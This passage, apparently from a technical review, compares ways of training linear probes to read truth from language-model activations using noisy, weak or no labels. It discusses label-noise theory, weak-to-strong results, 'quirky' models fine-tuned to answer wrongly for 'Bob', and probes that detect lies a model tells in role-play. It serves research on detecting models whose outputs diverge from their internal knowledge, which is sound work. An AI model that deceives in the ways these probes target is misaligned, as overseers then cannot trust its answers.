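Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) trace the problem of learning from randomly flipped labels to Angluin and Laird (1988). In *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, they prove that a mean-difference classifier has the same expected direction at any flip rate below one half. The result requires every label to have the same chance of being wrong, so it fails if, say, the labeller makes more mistakes on long questions.

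Logistic regression has no such guarantee. In a worst case constructed by Long and Servedio, a linear classifier can separate the data perfectly, but logistic regression does no better than guessing once any share of the labels flips at random. In the two-feature model, however, logistic regression also finds $u$. Flipping the sign of $s$ leaves the problem unchanged, so the probe has no component along $v$.

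Strong regularisation removes the problem in general. When $\theta$ is very short, every score is close to zero, and

$$\log(1+e^{-y\,\theta\cdot d}) \approx \log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\,y\,\theta\cdot d.$$

The average loss then depends on the data only through $m$ and is minimized at $\theta = m/(4\lambda)$. Heavily regularised logistic regression therefore gives the same direction as the mean difference and is equally resistant to random label flips.

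### Errors that follow the rival

Now suppose that a labeller gives the right answer on 80% of pairs and copies the rival feature on the other 20%. The rival happens to be right on half of those, so the labels are 90% accurate, far better than the careless labeller's 70%. The average of $yt$ is 0.8 and the average of $ys$ is 0.2, so

$$E[y\,d] = 0.8u + 3(0.2)v = 0.8u + 0.6v.$$

A pair's score along this direction is $0.8t + 1.8s$ plus noise. When truth and the rival differ, the score nearly always matches the rival, so the probe is about 51% accurate on truth and 99% accurate on the rival.

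LDA divides the two entries by the variances, 1.25 and 9.25. (These are total variances. The variances within the labelled groups would give the same direction with a different length.) The result is $0.64u + 0.065v$, so the score is about $0.64t + 0.19s$ plus noise. The weights are in roughly the same proportion as the labeller's 80% and 20%, so truth outweighs the rival, and accuracy returns to about 96%. Logistic regression with no penalty reaches about 94%.

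| Labeller | Labels right | Mean difference right | LDA right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips 30% at random | 70% | 98% | 98% |
| Copies the rival on 5% | 97.5% | 92% | 98% |
| Copies the rival on 10% | 95% | 75% | 97% |
| Copies the rival on 20% | 90% | 51% | 96% |
| Copies the rival on 50% | 75% | 50% | 67% |

The pattern of label errors can matter more than their rate. Labels that are 95% accurate can produce a worse mean-difference probe than labels that are 70% accurate if their errors correlate with a rival feature. When that feature is very salient, even a small correlation is enough to shift the probe's direction toward it.

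The table also shows a drawback of strong regularisation. It protects logistic regression against random flips by turning it into the mean difference, which fails with the copying labeller. Someone who doesn't know what kind of errors the labels contain can't choose the penalty on general principles.

Checking how often a probe agrees with its own training labels can signal a problem, even without any correct answers. With 20% copying, the mean-difference probe agrees with only 61% of its labels, whereas a probe along $u$ would agree with 88%. When a simple probe fits its labels this badly and another linear probe fits them well, the first has probably picked up something other than what mostly determined the labels.

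### When the covariance is unreliable

The results for LDA assume that we know the covariance, but a covariance matrix for 4,096-dimensional activations has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate. The estimated matrix has no inverse if there are fewer examples than dimensions. With slightly more examples than dimensions, it has an inverse, but its smallest variances are far too low. LDA divides by these variances, so it magnifies directions that contain little except noise.

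The covariance estimate is still poor with twice as many examples as dimensions. If the true variance were 1 in every direction, the estimates from 8,192 examples would range from about 0.09 to 2.9, by a standard result about random matrices. LDA would then give some directions more than thirty times as much weight as others because of estimation error alone. Unlabelled pairs can improve the estimate, since the total covariance doesn't depend on the labels.

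The usual remedy is to add a constant to every variance before dividing. In the two-feature model with 20% copying, adding 1 lowers LDA's accuracy from 96% to 92%, and adding 10 lowers it to 64%. As the constant grows, the direction approaches the mean difference again. The right constant depends on how much data there is and how strong the rival is, and the rival's strength is usually unknown.

A covariance matrix also describes only the data it was computed from. If the rival hardly varied among the training examples, LDA would not discount it, even if it varied a lot on new questions. *The Geometry of Truth* therefore applies the correction only to held-out examples from the training dataset and uses the plain mean difference on other datasets.

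### How many labels select one direction

Fitting a direction from scratch requires a lot of information from the labels. Suppose instead that we already have $K$ candidate directions, one of which gives the right answers, and we only need the labels to identify it. We choose the candidate that agrees with the most labels.

Consider the right candidate and one rival. Where the two give the same answer, a label can't favour either, so only the examples on which they disagree count. On each of these, the label sides with the right candidate with probability $1-\eta$ and with the rival with probability $\eta$. Score the first case as +1 and the second as −1. The average score is $1-2\eta$, and the rival can win only if the total over $n$ such examples is zero or less. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded numbers can stray from its expected value, gives

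$$P(\text{this rival wins}) \le e^{-n(1-2\eta)^2/2}.$$

There are at most $K$ rivals, so the chance that any of them wins is at most $K$ times this. Setting that equal to an acceptable failure rate $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{2\ln(K/\delta)}{(1-2\eta)^2}.$$

With 20 candidates, 30% of labels flipped and a 5% failure rate, $n$ is 75. The table shows $n$ for different numbers of candidates and fractions of flipped labels, with the failure rate held at 5%.

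| Candidates | No errors | 30% flipped | 45% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 75 | 1,199 |
| 1,024 | 20 | 125 | 1,986 |
| 1,048,576 | 34 | 211 | 3,372 |

The number of candidates has little effect on how many labels are needed. The second row matches Burns's upper guess of ten bits, and the third matches the combinations of Roger's 20 perpendicular probes. Even if each combination were a different feature, about 200 informative labels with 30% flipped would be enough to choose among them. The flip rate matters much more, because a label with a 45% chance of being wrong carries very little information.

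These counts are sufficient but not always necessary. A yes-no label with a 30% chance of being flipped at random carries at most 0.12 bits of information, compared with one bit for a correct label. Choosing among 20 candidates takes 4.3 bits, so identifying the right one reliably takes at least about 36 such labels, roughly half the number the formula gives.

The main limitation is that $n$ counts only examples on which the rival disagrees with the right candidate. If a rival is right 90% of the time, only one random example in ten is informative, so collecting 75 informative labels requires about 750 labels in total.

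By the same reasoning, the copying labeller's labels contained enough information to identify truth in the two-feature model. They match truth on 80% of the pairs where truth and the rival disagree, so a vote between $u$ and $v$ would need only about 21 such pairs to choose $u$ with 95% confidence. The problem was the mean difference, which weighted that information by the size of each feature in the activations.

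### Errors that coincide with a rival

Adding labels doesn't help if they have the same errors as a rival. Suppose the labels and the rival are both right on 90% of questions and wrong on the same 10%. On that 10%, where the rival differs from the truth, the labels always match the rival. The formula requires $\eta$ to be below one half on these questions, but here it is 1. More labels only make the wrong choice more certain, and LDA can't help either, because the rival fits the labels perfectly.

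Comparing probes with the training labels also stops working, because the probe that tracks the rival agrees with those labels best. The imitator in the Alignment Research Center's report poses the same problem.

*The Geometry of Truth* includes a real example of labels that track a feature other than truth. The researchers trained probes on a dataset called *likely*, whose labels reflect how probable a text is. The probes were accurate on Spanish-to-English translations, where probability and truth had a correlation of 0.95, but did worse than chance on datasets where the correlation was negative.

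### Experiments with a weaker model's labels

In the weak-to-strong paper, Burns and colleagues trained the small supervisors on correct labels, then trained larger models from the GPT-4 family on the supervisors' answers to new questions. On 22 language tasks, the larger models nearly always outperformed their supervisors, and the performance gap recovered (PGR) was often above 50% for the largest models. The PGR was only about 10% for predicting which chatbot answer people prefer.

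Most of these experiments trained all of the strong model's weights, but the researchers also tried linear probes on frozen models. They added a new linear classifier to each model and trained the strong model's classifier on labels from the weak model. The trends were similar to those with full training, but accuracy was lower.

The researchers report exact figures for an image version of the experiment. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image-recognition network that is 56.6% accurate on ImageNet, where the task is to name the object in a picture. The students were linear probes on two DINO networks, which had been trained on unlabeled images. The researchers trained each probe on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images and tested it on another 10,000.

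| Frozen network | AlexNet's accuracy | Probe on AlexNet's labels | Probe on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both probes were more accurate than the labels they learned from. The better network gave the more accurate probe but the lower PGR, because its ceiling was much higher. These networks had never seen the categories during training, so answers leaked into their training data can't explain the result. The researchers acknowledge that possibility for the language tasks.

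Another experiment directly compares random and systematic errors. The researchers trained weak probes on activations for SciQ, a set of science questions, using only the first $k$ entries of each activation. The student could use every entry, so it could copy any weak probe exactly. It was only slightly more accurate than the weak probes and agreed with them more often than they were right. When the researchers instead randomly flipped correct labels until they were only as accurate as the weak probes, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

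Another experiment combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a weak probe with 300 entries. The student recovered roughly the accuracy of the original weak probe. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as the two-feature model would predict.

In a more extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to each question stating whether the weak model had labeled the answer as correct, then trained all of the large model's weights on the weak model's labels. The large model could now easily learn to match those labels exactly by using the added sentence, and average PGR was 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks.

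In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. This is encouraging, but the researchers warn that it may not hold for human labels. Training on human text is much more likely to teach a model to represent human mistakes than those of a small model. The errors in human labels may therefore follow a feature that is much more salient in the student.

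### Whether training on weak labels makes an answer easier to read

Weak labels can also change the activations. Burns and colleagues first trained linear probes on the final layer of unmodified models. With correct labels, these probes averaged 72% accuracy on a subset of the language tasks, while training the whole model on them gave 82%. The final-layer activations evidently did not represent all of the answer linearly.

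The researchers then trained the whole model on weak labels, froze it, and fitted a new probe with correct labels. This probe reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap between 72% and 82%. It was also noticeably more accurate than the trained model's own answers. Training on weak labels had made the right answer easier to read linearly, even though the model's output still repeated some of the supervisor's errors.

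This result suggests that someone could train a model on many weak labels and then fit the probe with far fewer correct ones. It doesn't show how to find the answer without correct labels, because the last probe used them. It also means that changing the model's weights can raise a probe's accuracy above what it reaches on the original activations.

### When a probe outperforms its labels

The simplest theory treats labels and answers as functions of the question. Let $f$ be the right answer and $e$ the error of the weak labels. Let $P$ replace any function with the closest one that a linear probe can compute, where distance means average squared difference. With unlimited weakly labelled data, a probe fitted by least squares turns the labels $f+e$ into the predictions $Pf+Pe$. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, write the two errors as

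$$\begin{aligned}
\text{labels: } & \|e\|^2 = \|Pe\|^2 + \|e-Pe\|^2,\\
\text{probe: } & \|f-Pf\|^2 + \|Pe\|^2.
\end{aligned}$$

Both lines contain $\|Pe\|^2$, the part of the label error that a linear probe can express, so the probe outperforms its labels exactly when the part of their error it can't express is larger than the part of the truth it can't express. Random errors average out before this step. The probe may not learn a mistake that depends on a complicated combination of features, but it does learn one that follows a single readable feature.

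A labeller's accuracy is a poor measure of its usefulness. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the labellers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the student can express the labellers' largest errors.

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach a similar conclusion for a weak and a strong model that each have a linear classifier on fixed activations. When trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model copies errors that fall within what its own main directions of variation cover and the weak model's miss. The researchers estimated this overlap from activations without using labels, and the estimate predicted how performance varied in experiments that included 52 language models. It can rank likely results but can't show that a particular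 probe is right.

If a probe could express the weak labels, fitting it by least squares on unlimited data would reproduce them perfectly, errors included. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, show that a probe can still be more accurate than its labels when there are fewer labels than dimensions. In their model, the activations are random, a few directions have extra variance, and one of these determines the right answer. The weak supervisor is trained on less pronounced versions of the same features, with so few correct labels that it is barely better than guessing.

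The student then fits every weak label exactly, with the shortest possible $\theta$. Its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arctan(\rho)}{\pi},$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of the truth signal in its score to everything else. A ratio of 1 gives 75% and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. The theorem identifies a threshold in the number of weak labels. As the problem grows, accuracy tends to 100% above the threshold and to 50% below it. The slight advantage of each label over guessing adds up along the right direction, while the errors spread over many others.

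In this model, PCA can't recover the important directions from the same amount of data, so the labels provide information that the variance does not. But adding weak labels doesn't always help. Wu and Sahai expect, but do not prove, that the student will start imitating its supervisor once the labels greatly outnumber the dimensions. The sharp threshold also depends on truth lying exactly along one of the high-variance directions, and they expect more gradual changes in practice.

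Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from the opposite case, where unsupervised learning has already found a direction close to the correct one. Training on weak labels first determines the direction's sign, then moves it closer to the correct direction. The supervisor's bias limits how far the error can fall. The theorem assumes that the starting direction is close enough to the correct one, so it gives no guarantee when the most salient feature is not the one sought.

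The researchers fitted linear classifiers to activations from frozen training snapshots of two models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. Models with about a billion parameters labelled which of two responses was more helpful or harmless. The classifiers outperformed these labelling models on all but the earliest snapshots, and their performance then levelled off. For Pythia on harmlessness, the accuracy of a separate probe on the same snapshots accounted for about 90% of the variation in the results. Some of that link is expected because both measures come from linear classifiers on the same activations.

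Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, find that a student model trained on weak labels can fail to outperform its labeller, however many labels it gets, if the two learned from different mixes of examples. Cows, for example, usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a labeller trained on few exceptions, such as cows in deserts, may rely on the background. In their analysis, the student always outperforms the labeller, given enough weak labels, if exceptions are equally common in both sets of training data. Its advantage tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the two shares of exceptions.

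The length of training also matters. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove that, in a model with a nonlinear student and plentiful data, the student can reach almost perfect accuracy before it has fitted all the wrong labels. In their experiments, training the student until it fitted every label raised its errors to nearly the supervisor's level. Burns and colleagues found a similar decline when they trained large models on weak labels, but they needed correct labels to tell when to stop.

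A few correct labels are also hard to avoid because no method can always tell from weak labels alone whether training on them will reduce error. Li and Cai describe two cases with identical questions, weak labels and student predictions, but different right answers. Training on the first supervisor's labels increases the squared error by 1 in one case and reduces it by 3 in the other. The number of correct labels needed to choose among $k$ supervisors depends on at most $k-1$ unresolved directions, not on the thousands of dimensions in the activations.

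## Measured comparisons on the same activations

In theory, a probe trained on weak labels can be anything from nearly perfect to one that reproduces every label error, so comparing these probes with unsupervised methods requires experiments. A comparison is fairest when all the probes use activations from the same token and layer, train on the same pairs, and have their signs set using the same data. Few experiments meet all these conditions, and the experiments also use different kinds of labels.

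### The ceiling in the 2022 experiments

Burns and colleagues trained CCS and logistic regression on the same normalised pairs from 60% of each dataset's questions and tested them on the rest. They also gave logistic regression the correct labels for training. The table gives accuracies averaged over ten datasets. The direct answers are the model's own outputs, with the cut-off adjusted so that the two answers came up equally often.

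| Model | Direct answers | CCS | Logistic regression | CCS's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% | 17.7 points |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% | 7.6 points |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% | 16.4 points |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% | 13.1 points |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% | 7.7 points |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% | 12.5 points |

CCS's improvement over guessing was 63% as large as logistic regression's. Its improvement over the direct answers was only 24% as large. The comparison isn't quite even, since CCS used the test labels to set its sign and logistic regression had twice as many weights.

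The 12.5-point gap measures the benefit of having correct labels for questions from the same dataset, which people lack in the cases that motivate these methods. We can't use it to predict how well a probe trained on weak labels would do, because that depends on whether the errors in those labels are random or follow a rule the probe can learn.

Burns and colleagues also tried to make the models answer wrongly by starting each prompt with several incorrectly answered questions. This had little effect on most of the models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result is encouraging for CCS, but it comes from only one model and one kind of misleading prompt.

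### Models trained to give Bob wrong answers

Mallen and colleagues built a stronger version of this test by training the errors into the model. They fine-tuned eight language models, including Pythia models from 410M to 12B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, separately on each of twelve datasets. The resulting 96 "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follow a wrong rule when it contains Bob.

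Bob's rules are mistakes a person could plausibly make. Bob says a city is the capital of its region if it is the region's largest city. He considers a book's author correct if the first name is right, and a review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

The main test trains probes on Alice's easy questions, with correct labels, and then tests them on Bob's hard questions. On the training questions, the right answer and the answer the model is about to give are nearly always the same, so a probe could learn to predict either, but on Bob's questions they often differ. This is close to the Alignment Research Center's problem of the translator and the imitator, except that here the researchers know the right answers and can check which of the two a probe has learned.

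Logistic regression trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts had a PGR of 0.984, so the activations still contain the right answers when Bob's name appears. When a probe trained on Alice's easy questions does worse than this, the main problem is its direction rather than missing information.

Mallen and colleagues chose each probe's sign and layer using only the training distribution. They took the earliest layer at which the probe's margin over an AUROC of 0.5 was at least 95% of its best margin. If the best layer scored 0.90, for instance, they would use the first layer that scored at least 0.88. They preferred early layers because probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's output and so reproduced Bob's answers.

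The table gives average PGRs on Bob's hard questions. The AUROCs follow from the average floor of 0.53 and ceiling of 0.87.

| Method | Activations | Training questions | PGR | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Contrast pairs | Alice's easy | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Mean difference | Contrast pairs | Alice's easy | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Mean difference | End of question | Alice's easy | 0.69 | 0.76 |
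| Logistic regression | End of question | Alice's easy | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| LDA | End of question | Alice's easy | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| CCS | Contrast pairs | Alice's easy | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Pair-difference PCA | Contrast pairs | Alice's easy | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Pair-difference PCA | Contrast pairs | All | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| CCS | Contrast pairs | All | 0.15 | 0.58 |

With the same pairs, easy labels raise the PGR from 0.54 to 0.72 or 0.75. The labelled probes on pairs use the two activations side by side, so some of their advantage may come from the extra weights. But even without pairs, the mean difference and logistic regression outperform CCS and PCA, which suggests that the labels themselves help.

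The advantage varies a lot between datasets. For judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, logistic regression on pairs recovers 0.86 of the gap, against 0.35 for CCS and 0.37 for PCA. On sentiment, CCS recovers 0.93 and logistic regression 0.92. On addition, PCA does best, at 0.92.

### Datasets where the ratio breaks down

Like the authors dataset, capitals has an unstable PGR, because its floor (0.89) and ceiling (0.93) are only 0.04 apart. CCS trained on Alice's easy questions has a PGR of −14.59 on authors and −6.68 on capitals.

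A plain average of the eleven PGRs for CCS would be −1.46. Mallen and colleagues avoid this by averaging the AUROCs before computing the ratio, which gives the 0.54 in the table.

On capitals, CCS's PGR of −6.68 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.6, well below the 0.89 of a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels. The ratio exaggerates the failure, but CCS did do badly there. Without the two unstable datasets, the average PGR over the other nine is 0.75 for logistic regression on pairs, 0.73 for the mean difference on pairs, 0.58 for CCS and 0.60 for PCA. The labelled probes remain ahead by a slightly smaller margin. When CCS and PCA train on all the examples, their averages over the same nine datasets are 0.12 and 0.28, so the two unstable datasets don't explain that drop either.

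The PGR for modular addition also calls for some caution. The floor AUROC is 0.48 and the ceiling is only 0.60, so an AUROC difference of 0.012 changes the PGR by 0.1.

### Choosing trusted questions

Training on all the examples instead of only Alice's easy ones reduced the PGR from 0.54 to 0.15 for CCS and to 0.36 for PCA. A wrong sign can't be the reason, because these runs used Alice's correct labels to choose it. The unlabelled methods did worse when they used what should be their main advantage over methods that need labels, which is that they can train on any question, including the hard ones they will later have to answer.

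More likely, the extra examples change which feature is most salient. Suppose half the pairs come from Alice's prompts and half from Bob's, and truth has a variance of 2 in both. Bob's wrong answer has a variance of 0.5 in Alice's prompts, where the model doesn't need it, and 5 in Bob's, where the model is about to give it. On Alice's pairs alone, PCA finds truth. On the combined set, Bob's wrong answer has an average variance of 2.75, so PCA finds that instead (assuming the two features are uncorrelated and perpendicular). Hard questions could also make truth harder to find, since the model may represent their answers less clearly.

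Restricting the training set to Alice's easy questions is therefore a form of supervision, even if the method uses no labels. The restriction improved CCS by 0.39 of the gap, nearly twice the 0.21 that separates CCS from labelled logistic regression on the same pairs. It improved PCA by 0.18, a little less than the labels did.

It would be unusual to know which questions to trust without also having labels for them, because people usually trust a question when they can check its answer, and then they can label it too. Mallen and colleagues conclude that CCS and PCA "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". That seems right for this benchmark, though it could be too strong for cases where people know which situations are safe but can't label individual examples.

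Mallen and colleagues did find one advantage of the unlabelled methods, which rarely reproduce Bob's errors. Across layers and models, a CCS or PCA probe's performance on Alice's easy questions predicted its performance on Bob's questions well. Labelled probes were less predictable, and some that did very well on Alice's questions failed on Bob's. Someone who can only check probes on easy questions would therefore have more reason to trust a CCS probe that does well on them than a labelled probe that does, but fewer CCS probes did well.

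### Prompt wording and fine-tuning

All these results use one prompt template per dataset. For Mistral 7B, the researchers also drew the template at random from ten or more that differed in wording and grammar. In a third version, they put the varied texts into a standard frame that ended by asking whether the statement was factually correct.

| PGR on Mistral 7B | One template | Mixed templates | Mixed, standard ending |
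|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on pairs | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Mean difference on pairs | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| CCS | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| Pair-difference PCA | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| CCS, all examples | 0.23 | −0.05 | 0.39 |
| Pair-difference PCA, all examples | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.67 |

Mixing the templates made the unlabelled probes nearly useless, while the labelled probes lost much less performance. Differences in wording add variance unrelated to truth, and labels let a probe ignore most of it. The standard ending restored the unlabelled methods' performance. With it, PCA trained on all the examples did as well as logistic regression trained on Alice's easy examples, so a well-chosen prompt may sometimes remove the need to select trusted questions. However, these results come from only one model, and finding such a prompt without correct answers is also difficult.

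The results also depend on how the models were fine-tuned. The main experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. In a comparison that left out Pythia-12B, training all the weights instead lowered the PGR of logistic regression on pairs from 0.76 to 0.69 and raised that of CCS from 0.53 to 0.58. The gap between them roughly halved, from 0.23 to 0.11. It seems unwise to treat any of these gaps as a fixed property of the methods.

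### Labels with systematic errors

The benchmark's only comparison with noisy labels is the floor, which uses Bob's labels, where every error follows a rule. CCS and PCA reach an AUROC of about 0.71 when trained on Alice's easy questions, compared with 0.53 for the floor. Even the versions trained on all the examples score above the floor.

The ranking of the methods depends on the labels. Probes trained on correct labels for easy questions beat the unlabelled methods, which in turn beat probes trained on labels that consistently follow a wrong rule. The second comparison is less even than the first because the floor uses the last layer, where Bob's answer should be especially prominent because the model is about to print it, while CCS and PCA use earlier layers. Bob's labels are also an extreme case, since the rule determines all of them.

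Mallen and colleagues also took probes trained on Bob's labels and tested them on prompts that contained Alice's name. The model answered these prompts correctly, but the probes' predictions did not follow its answers. The probes had evidently learned something close to Bob's rule, which the model still computes when the answer doesn't require it.

### New topics and negated statements

Other experiments keep the labels correct and change only the kind of question. *The Geometry of Truth* trained probes on simple statements, such as which of two numbers is larger, and tested them on different datasets. For CCS, the researchers paired each statement about a city with its negation, and "larger than" statements with "smaller than" ones. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, the mean difference, logistic regression and CCS transferred about equally well. Probes trained on both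 kinds of number comparison were more than 95% accurate on Spanish-to-English translations with all three methods. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the mean difference did worse than the other two.

Methods with similar accuracy found different directions. When used to push the model's output towards "TRUE", the mean difference from cities and their negations produced 85% of the full shift in the 13B model, compared with 33% for logistic regression and 31% for CCS. In the 70B model, the figures were 81%, 61% and 55%. By this measure, CCS is closer to logistic regression than to the mean difference, although both of those methods use labels and CCS does not.

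Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain why including negated statements in the training data matters so much. They approximate an activation as

$$a \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average for the topic, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The direction $t_P$ points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones.

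A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds $t_G + t_P$. Among negated statements, the direction from false to true is $t_G - t_P$. Whether the probe ranks them correctly depends on

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = \|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2.$$

The probe's ranking is correct if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, reversed if $t_P$ is longer, and no better than guessing if they are the same length.

The lengths change from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that $t_P$ explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and $t_G$ only about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and in the middle layers $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$. This fits the reversed rankings at layers 4 to 10 and the later recovery. It also means a comparison at one layer may not hold at the next.

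Both labelled and unlabelled methods can remove $t_P$ if the training data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. $t_P$ cancels in the mean difference because $p$ averages to zero. For a statement paired with its negation, the normalised activations are $\tau(t_G + t_P)$ and $\tau(-t_G + t_P)$, so their difference is $2\tau t_G$. In this simplified model, PCA would find $t_G$ exactly, and the consistency loss would steer CCS away from $t_P$.

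Real activations contain more than these two directions. Bürger and colleagues trained probes on layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B with correct labels. They trained on five of six topics at a time and tested on the sixth. They then applied probes trained on the simple statements to replies the model gave in role-play, for example as an estate agent hiding a termite problem from a buyer. The table gives average accuracies and standard deviations over repeated training runs.

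| Method | New topics | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7% | 79 ± 8% |
| Mean difference | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 90.5 ± 1.5% |
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4% | 73 ± 12% |
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2% | 93.8 ± 1.5% |

TTPD, their own method, estimates $t_G$ from labels for both truth and negation, finds a second direction that detects negation, and fits a small classifier to the scores from the two directions.

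On new topics, logistic regression is slightly better than the mean difference, and CCS is much worse than both. On role-play, the mean difference is more than 11 points better than logistic regression and far more stable. This may be because logistic regression's adjustments for unrelated features stop helping when the text changes completely. Mallen and colleagues similarly found that the mean difference generalised from Alice's easy questions to her hard ones better than other labelled probes did, but not from Alice's prompts to Bob's.

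The role-play test is small. One of the researchers sorted 208 replies by hand and kept 49 clear lies and 55 clear truthful answers, so 11.5 points is about 12 replies. Most of the lies presumably came from prompts that gave the model a reason to lie, so a direction that responded to such prompts could score well without detecting whether the reply was true.

Classifiers also transfer less well to harder questions. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested four classifiers trained on labels, including the mean difference and logistic regression. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, that study found strong transfer across simple logical changes to statements but weaker transfer to broad question-answering benchmarks such as MMLU and TriviaQA.

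### Results from 2025 and 2026

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct recent comparison of CCS with labelled probes. It uses TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions come with correct and incorrect answers, and keeps all the answers to a question together in either the training or the test data. The labelled probe is logistic regression trained on correct labels.

| AUROC on TruthfulQA | CCS | Labelled probe | Difference |
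|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355 million) | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.14 |

CCS is much closer to the labelled probe in the two larger models. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the larger ones are also several years newer than GPT-2. All four are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so it is unclear whether the gap would keep shrinking.

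TruthfulQA favours reading a model's activations over asking it directly. On this dataset, asking Qwen2-7B how likely an answer was to be true gave an AUROC of 0.64, far below either probe. On three ordinary datasets, asking the model reached 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as a classifier trained on labelled activations.

Cho and colleagues also tested a simple rule with different numbers of correct labels. The rule uses the labels to reduce the activations to a few dimensions, then assigns each activation to the class with the nearer mean. On GPT-2, it reached an AUROC of 0.60 with 5 labels, 0.69 with 25 and 0.76 with 100. Even with 5 labels, it exceeded CCS, which scored 0.54 on the same model. On Qwen2-7B, the rule and logistic regression were within half a percentage point of each other up to 100 labels. With 400, the rule scored slightly higher, at 0.907 against 0.894.

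Without dimensionality reduction, the mean difference scored between 0.72 and 0.91 across the models. The reduction is easy to do once the labels exist, and it added a modest 0.057 on average.

The choice between the mean difference and a more flexible fit seems to matter mostly on hard cases. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared the mean difference with linear discriminant analysis (LDA) on concepts other than truth, using 400 training examples and activations of 2,048 to 2,560 dimensions. LDA's median advantage in AUROC was 0.008 overall, 0.002 on 54 easy cases and 0.117 on 22 hard ones. The paper calls the mean difference unsupervised, although the method uses correct labels to form the two groups.

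Wen and colleagues compared CCS with their own method, which also uses no human labels. Their method was 77% accurate on school mathematics, 91% on TruthfulQA and 68% on Alpaca, which is 10, 28 and 15 points higher than CCS at its best layer. This suggests that CCS fails to use a lot of the available information, but it isn't evidence about the effect of labels, because their method isn't a probe.

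Even a probe trained on correct labels may fail on other datasets. Cho and colleagues trained probes on labelled data from TruthfulQA and tested them on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims. The average AUROC was 0.66 for Qwen2-7B and 0.39, worse than chance, for Mistral-7B. On HaluEval, the probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The directions learned from the two datasets were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of 0.08.

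Training on several other datasets at once fixed much of this, raising the average to 0.91 for Qwen2-7B and 0.81 for Mistral-7B without any labels from the test dataset. It hardly helped the GPT-2 models. An unlabelled method could avoid the change of dataset by training directly on the new questions, but in Mallen and colleagues' experiments that kind of training led the method to pick up Bob's errors.

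## Combining unlabelled structure with labels

Labels and unlabelled questions might compensate for each other's weaknesses. A method could use the unlabelled questions to find candidate directions that matter for the task, then use a few trusted labels to rule out the wrong ones.

### Variance, consistency and labels in one objective

In spring 2023, a team at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, and elsewhere began work on a successor to CCS. Their method, VINC-S (variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision), uses several paraphrases of each question. For a direction $w$ of length 1, let $X$ and $Y$ be the scores of a question's "Yes" and "No" activations, averaged over its paraphrases. VINC-S looks for the direction that maximises

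$$J(w) = \alpha\left[\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Y)\right] - \beta V(w) - 2\gamma\,\text{Cov}(X,Y) + \kappa\,(w \cdot m)^2.$$

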